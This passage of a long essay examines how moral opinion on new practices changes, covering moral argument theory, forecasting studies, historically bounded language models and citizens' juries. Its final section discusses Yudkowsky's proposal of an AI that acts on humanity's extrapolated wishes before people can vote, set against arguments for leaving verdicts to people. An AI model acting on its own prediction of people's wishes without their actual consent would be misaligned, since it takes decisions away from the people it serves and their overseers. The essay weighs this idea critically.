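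The best evidence that acceptance followed reasons comes from experiments on paying organ donors. In a survey experiment with 3,417 Americans, published in 2015, Julio Elías, Nicola Lacetera and Mario Macis had some respondents first read how payments could relieve the organ shortage. Support for payment was 52% among those who had not read this and just over 70% among those who had. None of them had seen such a system at work, so familiarity can't explain the difference. In a second experiment, with 5,324 people, general information about the benefits of markets had no effect. Respondents apparently needed a reason to think that payment would solve this problem.

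The text gave one side of the case. In a later study, reported in 2019, the same economists asked 2,666 Americans about different ways of paying kidney donors, with different assumptions about how many more transplants would result. Many people supported or opposed payment whatever the number, but about 18% would switch to supporting it if it led to enough additional transplants. Respondents particularly disliked systems in which patients paid donors directly, because they thought this unfair to the poor.

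### Moral argument theory

None of these experiments lasted more than a few weeks, and moral change usually takes decades. Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, proposed a theory of the longer process in 2015. *Moral argument theory* holds that opinion drifts toward the positions best supported by arguments that nearly everyone accepts. It rests on four assumptions:

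1. People hear arguments for different moral opinions in daily life.
2. Nearly everyone cares about arguments from harm, violence, fairness and liberty, while arguments from authority, loyalty and purity matter mainly to conservatives.
3. People broadly agree about which kinds of argument can support which opinion, even when they disagree about the opinion.
4. An argument is more likely to change a person's mind if it is of a kind she cares about.

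It follows that one side of most issues has an *argument advantage*, meaning that people can defend it more easily with the widely accepted kinds of argument. Researchers measure this advantage with a survey. They ask respondents a yes-or-no question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. Respondents then tick which general arguments on a list, such as "someone acts unfairly", could justify their answer, and do the same for the opposite answer. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) gives the example of a respondent who thinks that arguments from fairness and harm support "yes" and that an argument from liberty supports "no". There are four widely accepted kinds, so "yes" scores 2/4 and "no" scores 1/4, which gives "yes" an advantage of 0.25. The researchers average this over all respondents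 to get a score between −1 and 1. Scores from liberals and from conservatives correlated at 0.92, so respondents were not simply choosing more of the widely accepted arguments for their own side.

A mathematical model shows how the advantage could move a whole population. In each round, an agent has a small chance *d* of hearing an argument for another agent's opinion. If the two disagree, a conservative switches with probability *s*, whichever side the argument supports. A liberal switches to the advantaged opinion with probability *s*, but switches away from it with the lower probability (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the advantage. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, and *p* its share in the whole population. The model's equations can then be rearranged as

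change in *l* = *ds* × [(*p* − *l*) + *a* × *l* × (1 − *p*)]

change in *c* = *ds* × (*p* − *c*)

Suppose the two groups are equally large, half of each holds the opinion, *a* is 0.5 and *ds* is 0.04. In the first round the liberal share rises to 50.5% and the conservative share stays at 50%. In the second round the conservative share rises by 0.01 percentage points. Over many rounds both shares rise, with the liberal share ahead.

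In these equations, the terms (*p* − *l*) and (*p* − *c*) describe people drifting toward the average of those they meet, as they would if they copied one another. Only the term containing *a* represents the quality of the arguments. Conservatives in the model therefore behave exactly like conformists, and the theory relies on a good deal of imitation even though it is about reasons.

The fourth assumption is the easiest to test by experiment. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) asked Americans how far they agreed with nine positions, on a scale from −100 to 100. A week later, participants answered again. Before doing so, one group read a short argument for each position based on harm or fairness, another read arguments based on authority, loyalty or purity, and a third read none. Of those who finished, 375 passed the attention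 checks. Arguments from harm and fairness raised agreement by about nine points among both liberals and conservatives, compared with the group that read none. The other arguments raised it by eight points among conservatives and had no clear effect on liberals. These shifts are small on a 200-point scale, and they may not have lasted, since participants answered immediately after reading the arguments.

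Survey data on political conversation fit the theory too. Eriksson and colleagues found that liberals who often discussed politics were more likely to hold liberal moral opinions than liberals who seldom did, especially where the argument advantage was large. Among conservatives, frequent discussion made little difference. If hearing about an issue were enough to change opinions, conservatives who often discussed politics should have shifted too. But the data don't establish that discussion changed liberals' opinions, since committed liberals may just enjoy talking about politics.

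### Forecasts and their results

The first large test, in 2019, used the General Social Survey, which has recorded Americans' views on moral issues since 1972. According to Jansson and Strimling, argument advantage explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion moved on 74 issues over 44 years. Arguments from authority, loyalty and purity explained little. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports a similar result for 35 American policies, with a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and the trend in opinion.

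These tests examined past changes in opinion, but the researchers measured the arguments in recent surveys, when respondents already knew which side was gaining and may have found that side's arguments easier to think of. To avoid this problem, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, registered forecasts for 102 opinions before the next survey's data came out.

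Their method converts an opinion's popularity into log-odds, the logarithm of the share who agree divided by the share who disagree. The forecast is

new log-odds = old log-odds + (α + β × advantage) × time,

where α and β come from past trends across all the issues. Using log-odds keeps the forecast between 0% and 100%. The researchers compared it with two rivals, one predicting no change and one extending each opinion's own past trend. The table gives the typical error of each method, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared errors.

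| Test | Argument advantage | No change | Past trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 opinion, predicted from data up to 2010 (63 opinions) | 4.5 points | 6.7 points | 5.3 points |
| 2021 opinion, predicted in advance (60 opinions) | 5.4 points | 5.7 points | 5.4 points |
| The same, without 14 opinions linked to major events | 4.0 points | 4.6 points | 4.3 points |

The registered forecast beat the prediction of no change, which was the standard its authors had set, but only by about a third of a point. It tied with a prediction based on the past trend. It got the direction of change right for 68% of the opinions, compared with 60% for the trend.

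Several events would have made opinion hard to forecast by any method. The pandemic delayed the survey and moved it online, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. George Floyd's murder and the attack on the US Capitol also shifted opinion on race, policing and extremist speech. Without the 14 opinions connected to these events, the forecast was more accurate than both alternatives and predicted the direction of change correctly 76% of the time. Excluding them seems fair, but the researchers had not planned this beforehand, so the weaker result for the full set of opinions should count for more.

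The forecasts run to 2030, so later surveys will test them over a longer period, when the theory should do better. *Mathematical model offers clear-cut answers to how morals will change over time* (2022), a press release from the institute, predicts that approval of spanking children will become a marginal view in the United States. American opinion on spanking moved by more than 11 points between 2018 and 2021.

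### Thirty-three issues in 94 societies

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues tested the theory on international surveys going back to the 1980s in *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025), because a theory that worked only in the United States might just describe American politics. They used data on 33 moral issues from 94 societies, though not every society had data on every issue. They also asked 965 people in the United States and Greece to rate the arguments, and the ratings from the two countries agreed almost perfectly.

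In the preregistered analyses, argument advantage correlated with the direction and speed of change at 0.87 for ten issues from one set of surveys and at 0.54 for 15 issues from another. Across all 33 issues, the correlation was 0.63. Opinion also moved faster in societies where people relied more on harm and fairness than on authority, loyalty and purity. The table shows some issues where argument advantage predicted the change and some where it did not. An odds figure of 1.9 means that the ratio of people who accept the practice to people who reject it grew by 90% in ten years.

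| Practice or policy | Argument advantage of accepting it | Odds of acceptance multiplied per decade by |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 0.57 | 1.90 |
| Equal rights for legal immigrants | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Divorce | 0.44 | 1.43 |
| Taking soft drugs | 0.23 | 1.70 |
| Abortion | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| Euthanasia | 0.19 | 1.26 |
| Adultery | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Keeping money one has found | 0.00 | 1.40 |
| Parents beating children | −0.28 | 1.15 |

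Attitudes to adultery count against the familiarity hypothesis, because people have always known about adultery but became less willing to accept it over these decades. Familiarity alone also cannot easily explain why opinions on such different subjects moved roughly in the order of their argument advantage.

The theory failed worst on immigration. Strimling and colleagues suggest this happened because the number of migrants rose and people began to worry about the consequences, whereas the theory assumes that circumstances and arguments stay the same. The theory was also wrong about parents beating children. Acceptance rose slightly across the 35 countries with data, contrary to the American trend.

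### Where the theory stops working

The theory assumes that arguments stay fixed, which seriously limits its use for new technologies. A 1977 survey of arguments about IVF would have measured an advantage that was about to change, because the birth of a healthy child weakened the case against IVF. The theory fits issues that people have debated for years, and none of the 33 issues was a new technology. The Institute for Futures Studies itself warns in a Swedish policy brief that the model is unsuitable for predicting opinion on subjects such as economics or technology.

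A related problem with the model is that an opinion with no supporters never spreads, however good the case for it, because agents hear arguments only for opinions that somebody already holds. The first supporters have to come from outside the process the model describes. In the case of life insurance, companies sent out salespeople to find them.

Both sides of the euthanasia debate have good arguments. Supporters appeal to suffering and to the freedom to choose one's death, and opponents to the wrong of killing and the danger to vulnerable patients. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling explains that opinion moves more slowly when both sides have strong arguments. The international data are consistent with this. The log-odds of accepting euthanasia rose, but at a little over a third of the rate for homosexuality.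 However, the score is the difference between the two sides' arguments, so it is near zero both when two strong cases cancel out and when hardly any of the listed arguments apply. The score alone therefore can't distinguish a hard moral problem from a trivial one.

Most importantly, the theory describes which arguments win, not whether they are sound. A false claim about harm counts as much in the survey as a true one. Under the theory, Kass's repugnance would also count as an appeal to purity, and would be expected to lose support over time whether or not it was wise. The polls cannot settle whether this trend is progress, as someone who thinks only harm, fairness and liberty matter morally can call it, or forgetting, as Kass would call it.

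### How reasons and familiarity can work together

Familiarity can make people more willing to consider an argument. The Prindle Institute (2023) makes this point about same-sex marriage in the United States, where many people, including the Republican politicians Rob Portman and Dick Cheney, discovered that someone they loved was gay. Their affection led them to take seriously an argument about discrimination that they might have dismissed from a stranger, and to apply it to other people's children as well as their own. The affection did not itself prove that the law was unfair.

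Familiarity with a technology can also give people evidence for accepting it. A couple whose neighbours have a healthy child through IVF become more used to the technique and also have reason to think it less dangerous than they had feared. Researchers can separate these effects in an experiment, but not from a national poll taken twenty years later.

On this view, familiarity mostly affects how quickly opinion changes, and arguments mostly affect the direction of the change. That fits the spread of contraception among couples who already had reasons to want it, and the failure of pet cloning to make people accept cloning. It does not fit Effron's finding that participants became more lenient toward plain wrongdoing without any argument in its favour. But the leniency disappeared when he asked them to judge by reason. Researchers could give the same instruction when asking about a practice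 that people have recently come to accept. If approval then fell, respondents had probably just got used to the practice.

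## Whether verdicts can be predicted from present values

Even on long-debated issues, the registered forecasts of moral argument theory were only slightly more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. Someone predicting the verdict on a new option has less information, and how much less depends on what they are predicting.

The easiest task is to extend a trend on a known issue, such as the share of Americans who approve of divorce. The forecaster has decades of polls, and the question stays the same. It is harder to forecast the verdict on an option that people have described but nobody has used. In 1930 there were no polls about IVF, but a well-informed person who heard the procedure described could have based a forecast on what people thought about childlessness, adultery, doctors and God.

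Values that nobody has yet put into words are the hardest to foresee. When doctors still hid cancer diagnoses, a thoughtful observer might have guessed that patients would one day insist on hearing them, but a right not to know would have been much harder to foresee. An ordinary questionnaire cannot test whether people can foresee such a value, because the pollster would have to list it among the options.

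### How well people forecast social change

*Insights into the Accuracy of Social Scientists' Forecasts of Societal Change* (2023), by Igor Grossmann and colleagues, reports two tournaments that tested how well social scientists could predict social trends. Teams received past US data on life satisfaction, political polarization, ideological preferences, mood on social media, and racial and gender bias, and made monthly forecasts for the coming year. In the first tournament, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts. In the second, six months later, 120 teams submitted 546, and teams from the first could revise their forecasts using new data.

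The researchers compared these forecasts with three simple methods that require no social science. One predicts the average of past figures, another predicts the latest figure and treats any later changes as random, and the third extends a straight line through past figures. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than these methods, or than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Scientists did better if they knew the subject, worked in interdisciplinary teams, used simple models and relied on past data. The forecasts covered the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, which was unusually hard to predict, but the simple methods were tested on the same period.

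For *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments of Societal Change* (2023), Cendri Hutcherson and colleagues asked 717 scientists and 394 other Americans in spring 2020 whether various social and psychological measures would rise or fall. The scientists' answers were about as accurate as chance, and expertise did not help. Six months later, the researchers asked people which way the same measures had moved, and the scientists again did about as well as chance. People who predict by intuitively extending trends may therefore be wrong about the trends themselves.

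Neither project covered verdicts on new technologies, where the evidence is mixed and mostly anecdotal. Early writers on IVF foresaw its uses better than its scale, and people at risk of Huntington's disease often misjudged whether they would take the test for it.

### Scenarios without odds

Some philosophers have given up on predicting verdicts and instead try to describe the possible ones. Tsjalling Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink developed *technomoral scenarios*, stories in which a technology and the morality around it change each other. Their example in *Exploring Techno-Moral Change* (2009) was an obesity pill.

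The writer of a scenario starts by describing current moral beliefs about the subject and how they came about. She then introduces the technology and works out who would object and who would reply, drawing on a catalogue of arguments that recur in disputes over new technologies. These include appeals to consequences, rights, fairness and the good life, as well as stock claims such as "we will get used to it". Finally, she imagines how people might settle the dispute and uses the new moral situation as the starting point for another round.

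Someone applying the method to IVF in 1930 might have begun with the belief that infertility was a private misfortune. In her story, once doctors could treat it, some couples would claim a right to treatment, and others would ask what happened to unused embryos. She could have ended the story with either a church-led ban or clinics in every city and a lasting dispute over the embryos.

Both endings would have been reasonable, and the method does not indicate which was more likely. Two writers can therefore start from the same facts and reach opposite conclusions, and no later event will show that either used the method badly. This is a limitation rather than a failure, because Swierstra and his colleagues meant the scenarios to prepare people for debate. Scenarios can also address values nobody has yet expressed, which few other methods can do. A story written in 1965 about a patient who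 begged her doctor not to tell her would have been useful even without a probability. Forecasters could also use scenarios to list possible verdicts and then assign the odds themselves.

### A model that stops reading in 1930

People today cannot take a fair test of predicting past verdicts, because they already know them. Most language models, which learn to produce text by predicting the next word in huge collections of writing, have the same problem. Asking a current model to pretend that it is 1930 does not reliably remove what it learned about later years.

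A *historically bounded language model* avoids this by training only on text from before a fixed date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents one with 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Talkie learned from 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. The cutoff is 1931 because works from before then were in the public domain in the United States.

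In an early attempt to measure how well the language model talkie could anticipate the future, Levine and colleagues calculated the probability it assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The descriptions became less probable for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the trend levelled off. This measure does not test whether the model can forecast moral verdicts. A sentence about a computer could also score as improbable because its vocabulary is unfamiliar, even if the model would have predicted the event.

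A study from September 2026 comes closer to moral judgment, though it did not test forecasting either. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to a model from the past changes how people see the past. They randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to chat with either talkie or GPT-5.5, a current model, and try to guess its moral judgments. Before and after, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people a century ago had valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who used talkie, and only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5.

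For the guessing game, Yakura and colleagues had both models complete sentences on twelve moral subjects, including contraception, euthanasia, the death penalty and marriage between people of different races. The models took opposite sides on ten. Yakura and colleagues do not say which ten, so contraception may not be among them.

The study does not support the conclusion that a forecaster in 1930 who relied only on the values of her time would have been wrong about ten subjects out of twelve. The researchers chose contested subjects, some of them partly because opinion had moved a long way. GPT-5.5 is also an imperfect substitute for public opinion today. In 94 of 300 trial answers it commented on the question instead of taking a side, so the researchers had to make it choose.

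Talkie is also an uncertain guide to opinion in 1930. Its side matched the oldest available poll on five of the eight subjects taken from old Gallup questions, and coin tosses would match four on average. Those polls date from 1936 to 1969, so some of the mismatches may reflect real changes of opinion after 1930. Talkie was also trained only on writing that was published and preserved, which probably includes little by working-class women who wanted to avoid another pregnancy in 1930.

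Even if talkie represented the views of 1930 perfectly, its judgment of a practice would not be a forecast of how people would later judge it. A person can think contraception is wrong and correctly predict that her grandchildren will accept it. To test forecasting, researchers would have to ask the model what later generations will think, which Yakura and colleagues had no reason to do.

### Machines that forecast values

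Others have tried to build forecasting into AI systems. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worried that AI systems trained on today's preferences would entrench today's moral mistakes. For *ProgressGym*, they adapted Meta's Llama 3 models to texts from each of nine centuries, from the 13th to the 21st, and used the adapted models as stand-ins for the people of each period. In one of their tasks, PG-Predict, an AI learns from each century's preferences in turn. Its score depends on how close its values come to those of the stand-ins, with more weight on later centuries. The researchers measured values on 19 dimensions, using about 5,000 questions.

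The study compared an AI that just followed the latest preferences with others that projected earlier changes forward. The table gives the better of two variants of each method, under two standard techniques for training a model on preferences. Each score is a sum of similarities and has no natural unit.

| Method | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Direct preference optimization |
|---|---|---|
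| Follow the latest preferences | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Project forward, simple version | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| Project forward, more complex version | 29.5 | 30.1 |

Projecting helped with one training technique and slightly hurt with the other, and an AI that did not project scored highest. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their stand-ins reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. One likely reason is that Llama 3 had been trained on modern text before any medieval writing, so the 13th-century model already contained information about the 20th century.

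*Beyond Static Snapshots* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used real answers from the World Values Survey, in which people in China and the United States answered many of the same questions in three rounds, around 2006, 2011 and 2017. The researchers divided respondents by sex, age, education and income into 28 Chinese and 23 American groups, and recorded each group's most common answer to each question. They trained language models on the changes between the first two rounds, then had them predict the answers in the third.

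The table shows the score of their best specially trained model on each set of questions. The scores are roughly percentages, with partial credit for near misses on ten-point scales.

| Questions | Told only who the group is | Trained, and told its previous answer | Also told about major events |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, used in training | 59.8 | 71.2 | 81.8 |
| United States, used in training | 54.1 | 76.1 | 80.2 |
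| China, not used in training | 57.7 | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| United States, not used in training | 50.3 | 72.4 | 77.3 |

These gains come from too easy a comparison. The models in the first column were not given the group's previous answers, and the main comparison omits the most obvious baseline, a forecast that every group will repeat its previous answer. If a group's most common answer stayed the same on four questions out of five, that forecast would score about 80. Grossmann's tournaments suggest that such a baseline can be hard to beat.

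The events also give the models an advantage, because those for the American groups date from 2012 to 2016, and a forecaster in 2011 could not have known about them. The language models are recent enough that their training data could also cover life after 2017, and perhaps the survey itself. Even for questions not used in training, the model already had the group's earlier answer on the same subject. Pi and colleagues therefore tested how well models can extend trends with some help from hindsight, and their scores are little evidence of how well the models would predict verdicts on options that no one has been asked about.

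### People who change their answers

People sometimes judge the same case differently at different times, which also limits how well anyone can predict an individual's moral judgment. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Vijay Keswani and colleagues asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the cases in later sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to the same case about 6 to 20% of the time. Simple AI models trained on these answers were less accurate for people whose answers were unstable, and became less accurate over time.

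If a person's answers to the same case vary, even a perfect model cannot always predict them. Suppose she chooses patient A with probability *p* each time she sees a case, independently of her earlier answers. Two of her answers will then differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If they differ 20% of the time, *p* is about 0.89, so a perfect model would predict her next answer correctly only 89% of the time. If they differ 6% of the time, the limit is 97%. These limits are lower if her answers change mostly on a few cases that she finds very hard.

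Random changes of mind matter much less to a forecast about a whole society, because they largely cancel out. A poll can show a steady 60% in favour while many respondents waver. But some participants in the kidney study seemed to have changed how they weighed the patients' characteristics. An AI would have to distinguish such changes from random ones, or it could miss the start of a real shift in values or mistake passing moods for one.

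### What a fair test would look like

A fair test of whether a machine can forecast a verdict would be to ask a bounded model what people will come to think of an option absent from its training text. None of the studies above did this. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) mentions such retrospective forecasting, but only as a future use for its bounded model.

Writing a neutral description is difficult. For IVF, the researchers might tell a model whose training text ends in 1930 that a physician takes an egg from a wife whose tubes are closed, joins it with her husband's seed in a glass vessel, and returns it to her womb. This description is close to the one Gallup gave people in 1978, but it omits the embryos that doctors discard and the danger to the child. A description that emphasized these would invite a different answer. One solution is to have supporters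 and opponents of IVF each write a version and to report the results for both. The researchers should also check that the model interprets the words as intended. When Yakura and colleagues asked talkie to complete a sentence about ending a pregnancy, it completed the sentence as if the phrase meant childbirth.

A description of brain death should not use the term "brain death", because people took years to settle on that concept. The researchers could instead describe a man whose brain has stopped for good while a machine breathes for him and his heart beats. They could then ask whether doctors will come to call him dead, though even the word "dead" is a hint, and whether surgeons may take his heart. A list of answers written in advance would probably omit Japan's compromise of 1997, which made the answer depend on a donor card.

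The questions must also specify whose verdict counts, when, and whether it is a matter of opinion, law or practice. "Will people accept IVF?" is too vague to score, but "Will most American adults favour this procedure for married couples in the month after the first birth?" can be scored, and the answer is yes. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A model that gave yes a 70% probability would score 0.09, and one that gave it 20% would score 0.64. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The researchers should publish the questions, wording and scoring rule before running the model, or they could keep rewording the description until the forecast matched the known outcome.

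Researchers should give talkie several possible verdicts and measure the probability it assigns to each, rather than ask it for a verdict in conversation. The evidence comes from *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well language models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Talkie came first among seven models whose inner workings are open to researchers when the test compared the probability each model assigned to authentic answers with the probability it assigned to false or anachronistic ones. It did badly when the models had to write their own answers. Its better version scored 32.9 on writing passages to fit a given period and author, while GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and authentic passages would average about 90.

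Later text can leak into a bounded model. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the current one has information about the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced one leak in their own model to journals that libraries had catalogued by the year they began, which meant that a volume discussing the Civil Rights Act of 1964 was treated as older than 1913. They also tested models for leaks with questions about 1,744 historical events. The conversational version of talkie showed knowledge of 0.9% of those after 1930, even under a lenient standard. This is reassuring about events, but Luo and colleagues warn that later social values are harder to detect. For example, a model could absorb a tolerant attitude to contraception from a mislabelled 1965 book without learning any dates from it.

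Talkie's conversational training is another source of modern influence, because Levine and colleagues used Claude, a current AI, to judge its answers. The test should use the version from before that training. Researchers could also compare models whose training text ends at different dates. If a model with a 1913 cutoff predicted the acceptance of IVF about as well as one with a 1930 cutoff, a few stray documents from the 1970s would be a less likely explanation for the success, unless both models had trained on the same mislabelled books.

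### Too few cases, and forecasts that change the result

IVF and brain death come to mind as test cases because both became famous and most countries accepted them in some form. A model that always predicted acceptance would do well on a list of such cases. The test should therefore include options that people refused, such as human cloning and, in most countries, the sale of kidneys. It should also include options that attracted too little interest for anyone to poll the public about them, though their obscurity makes them hard to find. The best safeguard against biased selection would be to draw cases at random from a catalogue of inventions compiled by someone who did not know what the test was for.

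Even then there would be few cases. Guessing ten yes-or-no verdicts by coin toss gives at least eight right answers about 5% of the time, so a model would need nine to be convincing. That calculation assumes the verdicts are independent. But many of the same churches argued about separating sex from reproduction in response to the pill, IVF and embryo research, so a model that was right about one would probably be right about the others for the same reason. Verdicts from more countries add less evidence than they seem to, because legislators read each other's laws and patients travel.

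The alternative is to make forecasts now about options that people have not yet judged, such as embryo models or a 28-day limit on embryo research, and wait for the verdicts. No later text could leak into such a forecast, but the forecast could affect the verdict. If a respected model predicted that most people would accept edited babies by 2045, investors might fund clinics and some opponents might give up. A forecast of public horror could lead to an early ban, which could then help keep opinion hostile. Qiu and colleagues included this problem in another of their tasks, in which the stand-in for human values learns from the AI's answers.

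Sealing the forecasts until people have reached a verdict would keep the forecasts from influencing it, but nobody could use them to make a decision before then. A test on the past has a similar weakness, because talkie's predictions can't affect what Americans thought in 1978. A good score would show only how well it predicts the verdicts of people who never hear its forecasts.

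## Whether verdicts should be left to people even if an AI could predict them

No study has yet shown that an AI can forecast a society's verdict on a new option. If an AI could do this without error, governments could skip the commissions and court cases and let it put the predicted verdict into effect at once. Some people think this would be an improvement, while others think something would still be missing.

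### Acting on what people would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if it were wiser. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond that is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has followed his request without giving him what he wanted.

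An AI following the proposal would do for everyone what a well-informed friend could do for Fred. It would model how people would think if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together for longer. It would then act where these people agreed, and their agreement is humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV). A clear, strong wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so a majority vote would not settle what counts as agreement. If the AI could not predict what people would come to want, it would leave their options open and wait.

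Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is attractive mainly because it takes into account that people, including the programmers, may be morally mistaken. Yudkowsky points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from marriage between Black and white people. An AI tied to the opinions of 1800 would have preserved that revulsion. CEV is meant to identify in advance what people will later be ashamed of.

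Yudkowsky also wanted safeguards. He suggested the AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, though he soon decided this rule might not belong in the first version. A "Last Judge" might inspect the predicted outcome and switch the AI off, but could not edit the outcome. He expected direct voting to take over once people were wise enough, and he denied that a CEV would have any moral authority over someone who disagreed with it. The dispute is therefore mostly about what the AI may do before people can vote.

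### The procedural argument

The case for leaving verdicts to people has three premises:

1. People who must live under a rule are owed a part in making it.
2. An accurate prediction that people would agree to something is not their agreement.
3. Taking part in a decision changes what people value, so there may be no settled verdict to predict until they have taken part.

If these premises are true, a predicted verdict lacks *procedural legitimacy*, the authority a decision gets from who made it and how, whether or not it is correct.

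The philosopher David Estlund defends a version of premise 1 in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He argues that knowing what everyone ought to do does not by itself give an expert the right to make them do it. Political power needs a justification that all reasonable people can accept, and they disagree about who the experts are. Estlund does not think fairness alone is enough to give democracy authority, because tossing a coin is also fair. In his view, democracy has authority partly because it tends to produce better decisions than chance would.

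A defender of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) could answer that it uses the AI only to predict people's own wishes, not as a moral expert. But somebody has to decide which changes to a person count as improvements. Yudkowsky concedes that the programmers would choose the starting definition, and that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". People could reasonably reject the programmers' definition even if every prediction based on it were correct.

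Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, makes a related argument about AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Because people disagree about morality, he thinks designers should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs can endorse, rather than the one true moral theory. He considers three ways to find them: starting from values that many cultures already share, such as human rights; combining people's opinions, by voting or other methods; and asking what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. This last choice is hypothetical, so by premise 2 it cannot replace a real one.

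Premise 2 is easiest to accept in medicine. A surgeon who is certain that a man would give his brother a kidney still has to ask him. If a patient is unconscious, however, doctors act on what they think the patient would want. A prediction can stand in for an answer when the person cannot give one. This matters for embryo editing, because the child cannot be consulted, but an AI would still have to ask adults who can speak for themselves.

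Premise 2 is weaker for laws than for operations, because no law has everyone's consent. The Dutch senators who opposed creating embryos for research lost narrowly. They could argue, vote and try again, but the law did not need their agreement. So for laws, premise 2 adds little to premise 1.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky writes that his most painful memories are of times when "other people thought they knew better than me" and acted on his behalf. He thinks people should not act on a guess about a friend's wishes unless the friend would readily agree, because people guess badly and like running each other's lives. An accurate, well-designed AI would have neither fault, but a person can still resent not being asked, even when the guess was right.

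### Citizens' juries on embryo editing

Premise 3 is a claim about what happens when people deliberate, so it needs evidence. One source is the *citizens' jury*, a small group of people who hear from experts, discuss a question for several days and make recommendations.

Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022) describes a jury of 21 people who met near Cambridge for four days that September. Seven had a genetic condition, nine were parents of someone with one, and five were other close relatives. The organizers chose them from 95 eligible applicants, partly at random, and reserved extra places for ethnic minorities and for people who had considered having their embryos tested. The speakers included geneticists, one bioethicist who argued for editing and one who argued against it, and a Christian and a Muslim scholar.

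The organizers asked the jurors whether there were "any circumstances" in which the government should consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious genetic conditions. They told them to assume that editing would be perfectly accurate. At the end of the second day, 16 jurors said yes, two said no and three did not know. Some jurors then complained that the word "any" made it hard to say no, and the facilitators replaced the yes-or-no vote with a scale from 0 to 10.

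| Position on the scale | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10: the government should be debating a change now, or close to this view | 5 | 13 |
| 7–8: consider a change, but only with strong guarantees, or close to this view | 11 | 4 |
| 6: uncertain, leaning towards yes | 3 | 2 |
| 4–5: undecided or leaning towards no | 0 | 0 |
| 2–3: perhaps in the future, but not now, or close to this view | 2 | 2 |
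| 0–1: never, or close to this view | 0 | 0 |

Wellcome Connecting Science gives the result as 17 to 4, apparently counting the two jurors who leaned towards yes among the four. In their independent *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report*, Curato, Parry and van Dijk (2023) write that all the jurors thought the government should consider a debate. The votes match this only loosely, in that nobody ruled out a change for ever.

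A day of discussion made support stronger but left the number of jurors on the yes side at 19. The organizers took no vote before the experts spoke, so nobody knows how many jurors changed their minds because of the evidence. The votes themselves are therefore weak support for premise 3.

The jury's 15 recommendations support it better. The jurors wanted editing to be available through the National Health Service, but only for an agreed set of conditions and only when there was no alternative. They ruled out enhancement. They also wanted the law to protect people from discrimination for having been edited, and asked how many generations that protection should cover. Few people would have had an opinion on that question before the jury met, and a pollster probably wouldn't have thought to ask it.

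One juror's account suggests a difficulty for CEV as well. The juror was diagnosed at 16 and would have wanted the condition gone then. At nearly 50, the juror would not remove it, but said the answer might be different a week before the next operation. An AI could not work out which of these selves to listen to just by knowing more. Yudkowsky would have the AI hold back when a person's wishes conflict or are unpredictable. That is sensible, but new options often produce such wishes, so the AI might hold back on many of the questions people most wanted it to answer.

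The jury was not a sample of the British public, and the body that commissioned it belongs to a genome research organization. Curato and colleagues found that some jurors who were already marginalized in society also felt marginalized in the discussions. When jurors from ethnic minorities raised unequal access to healthcare, the table discussions made little progress on it, although the jury eventually agreed that equity should be part of every recommendation. Three more people with sickle cell disease or thalassaemia, all Black British, were meant to take part but were too ill.

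An earlier jury in Australia had a broader task. According to the Australian Department of Health's *Is human gene editing good for our health?*, the jurors had to decide under what circumstances to allow human gene editing. According to *Genome Editing* (2021), a blog post quoting the interim report, 23 Australians met in Canberra for four days in June 2021 and made twelve recommendations, which also covered embryo research and mitochondrial donation. The University of Canberra describes the jurors as cautiously enthusiastic, with concerns about equity and ethics.

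Both juries suggest that people without professional expertise can reach detailed conclusions about an unfamiliar option within a week. Like CEV, a citizens' jury aims to find out what people would think if they knew more, but its members can object to the question. Neither jury could change the law, and 21 patients have no more right than an AI to bind a whole country.

### Unfair procedures, lawful wrongs and delay

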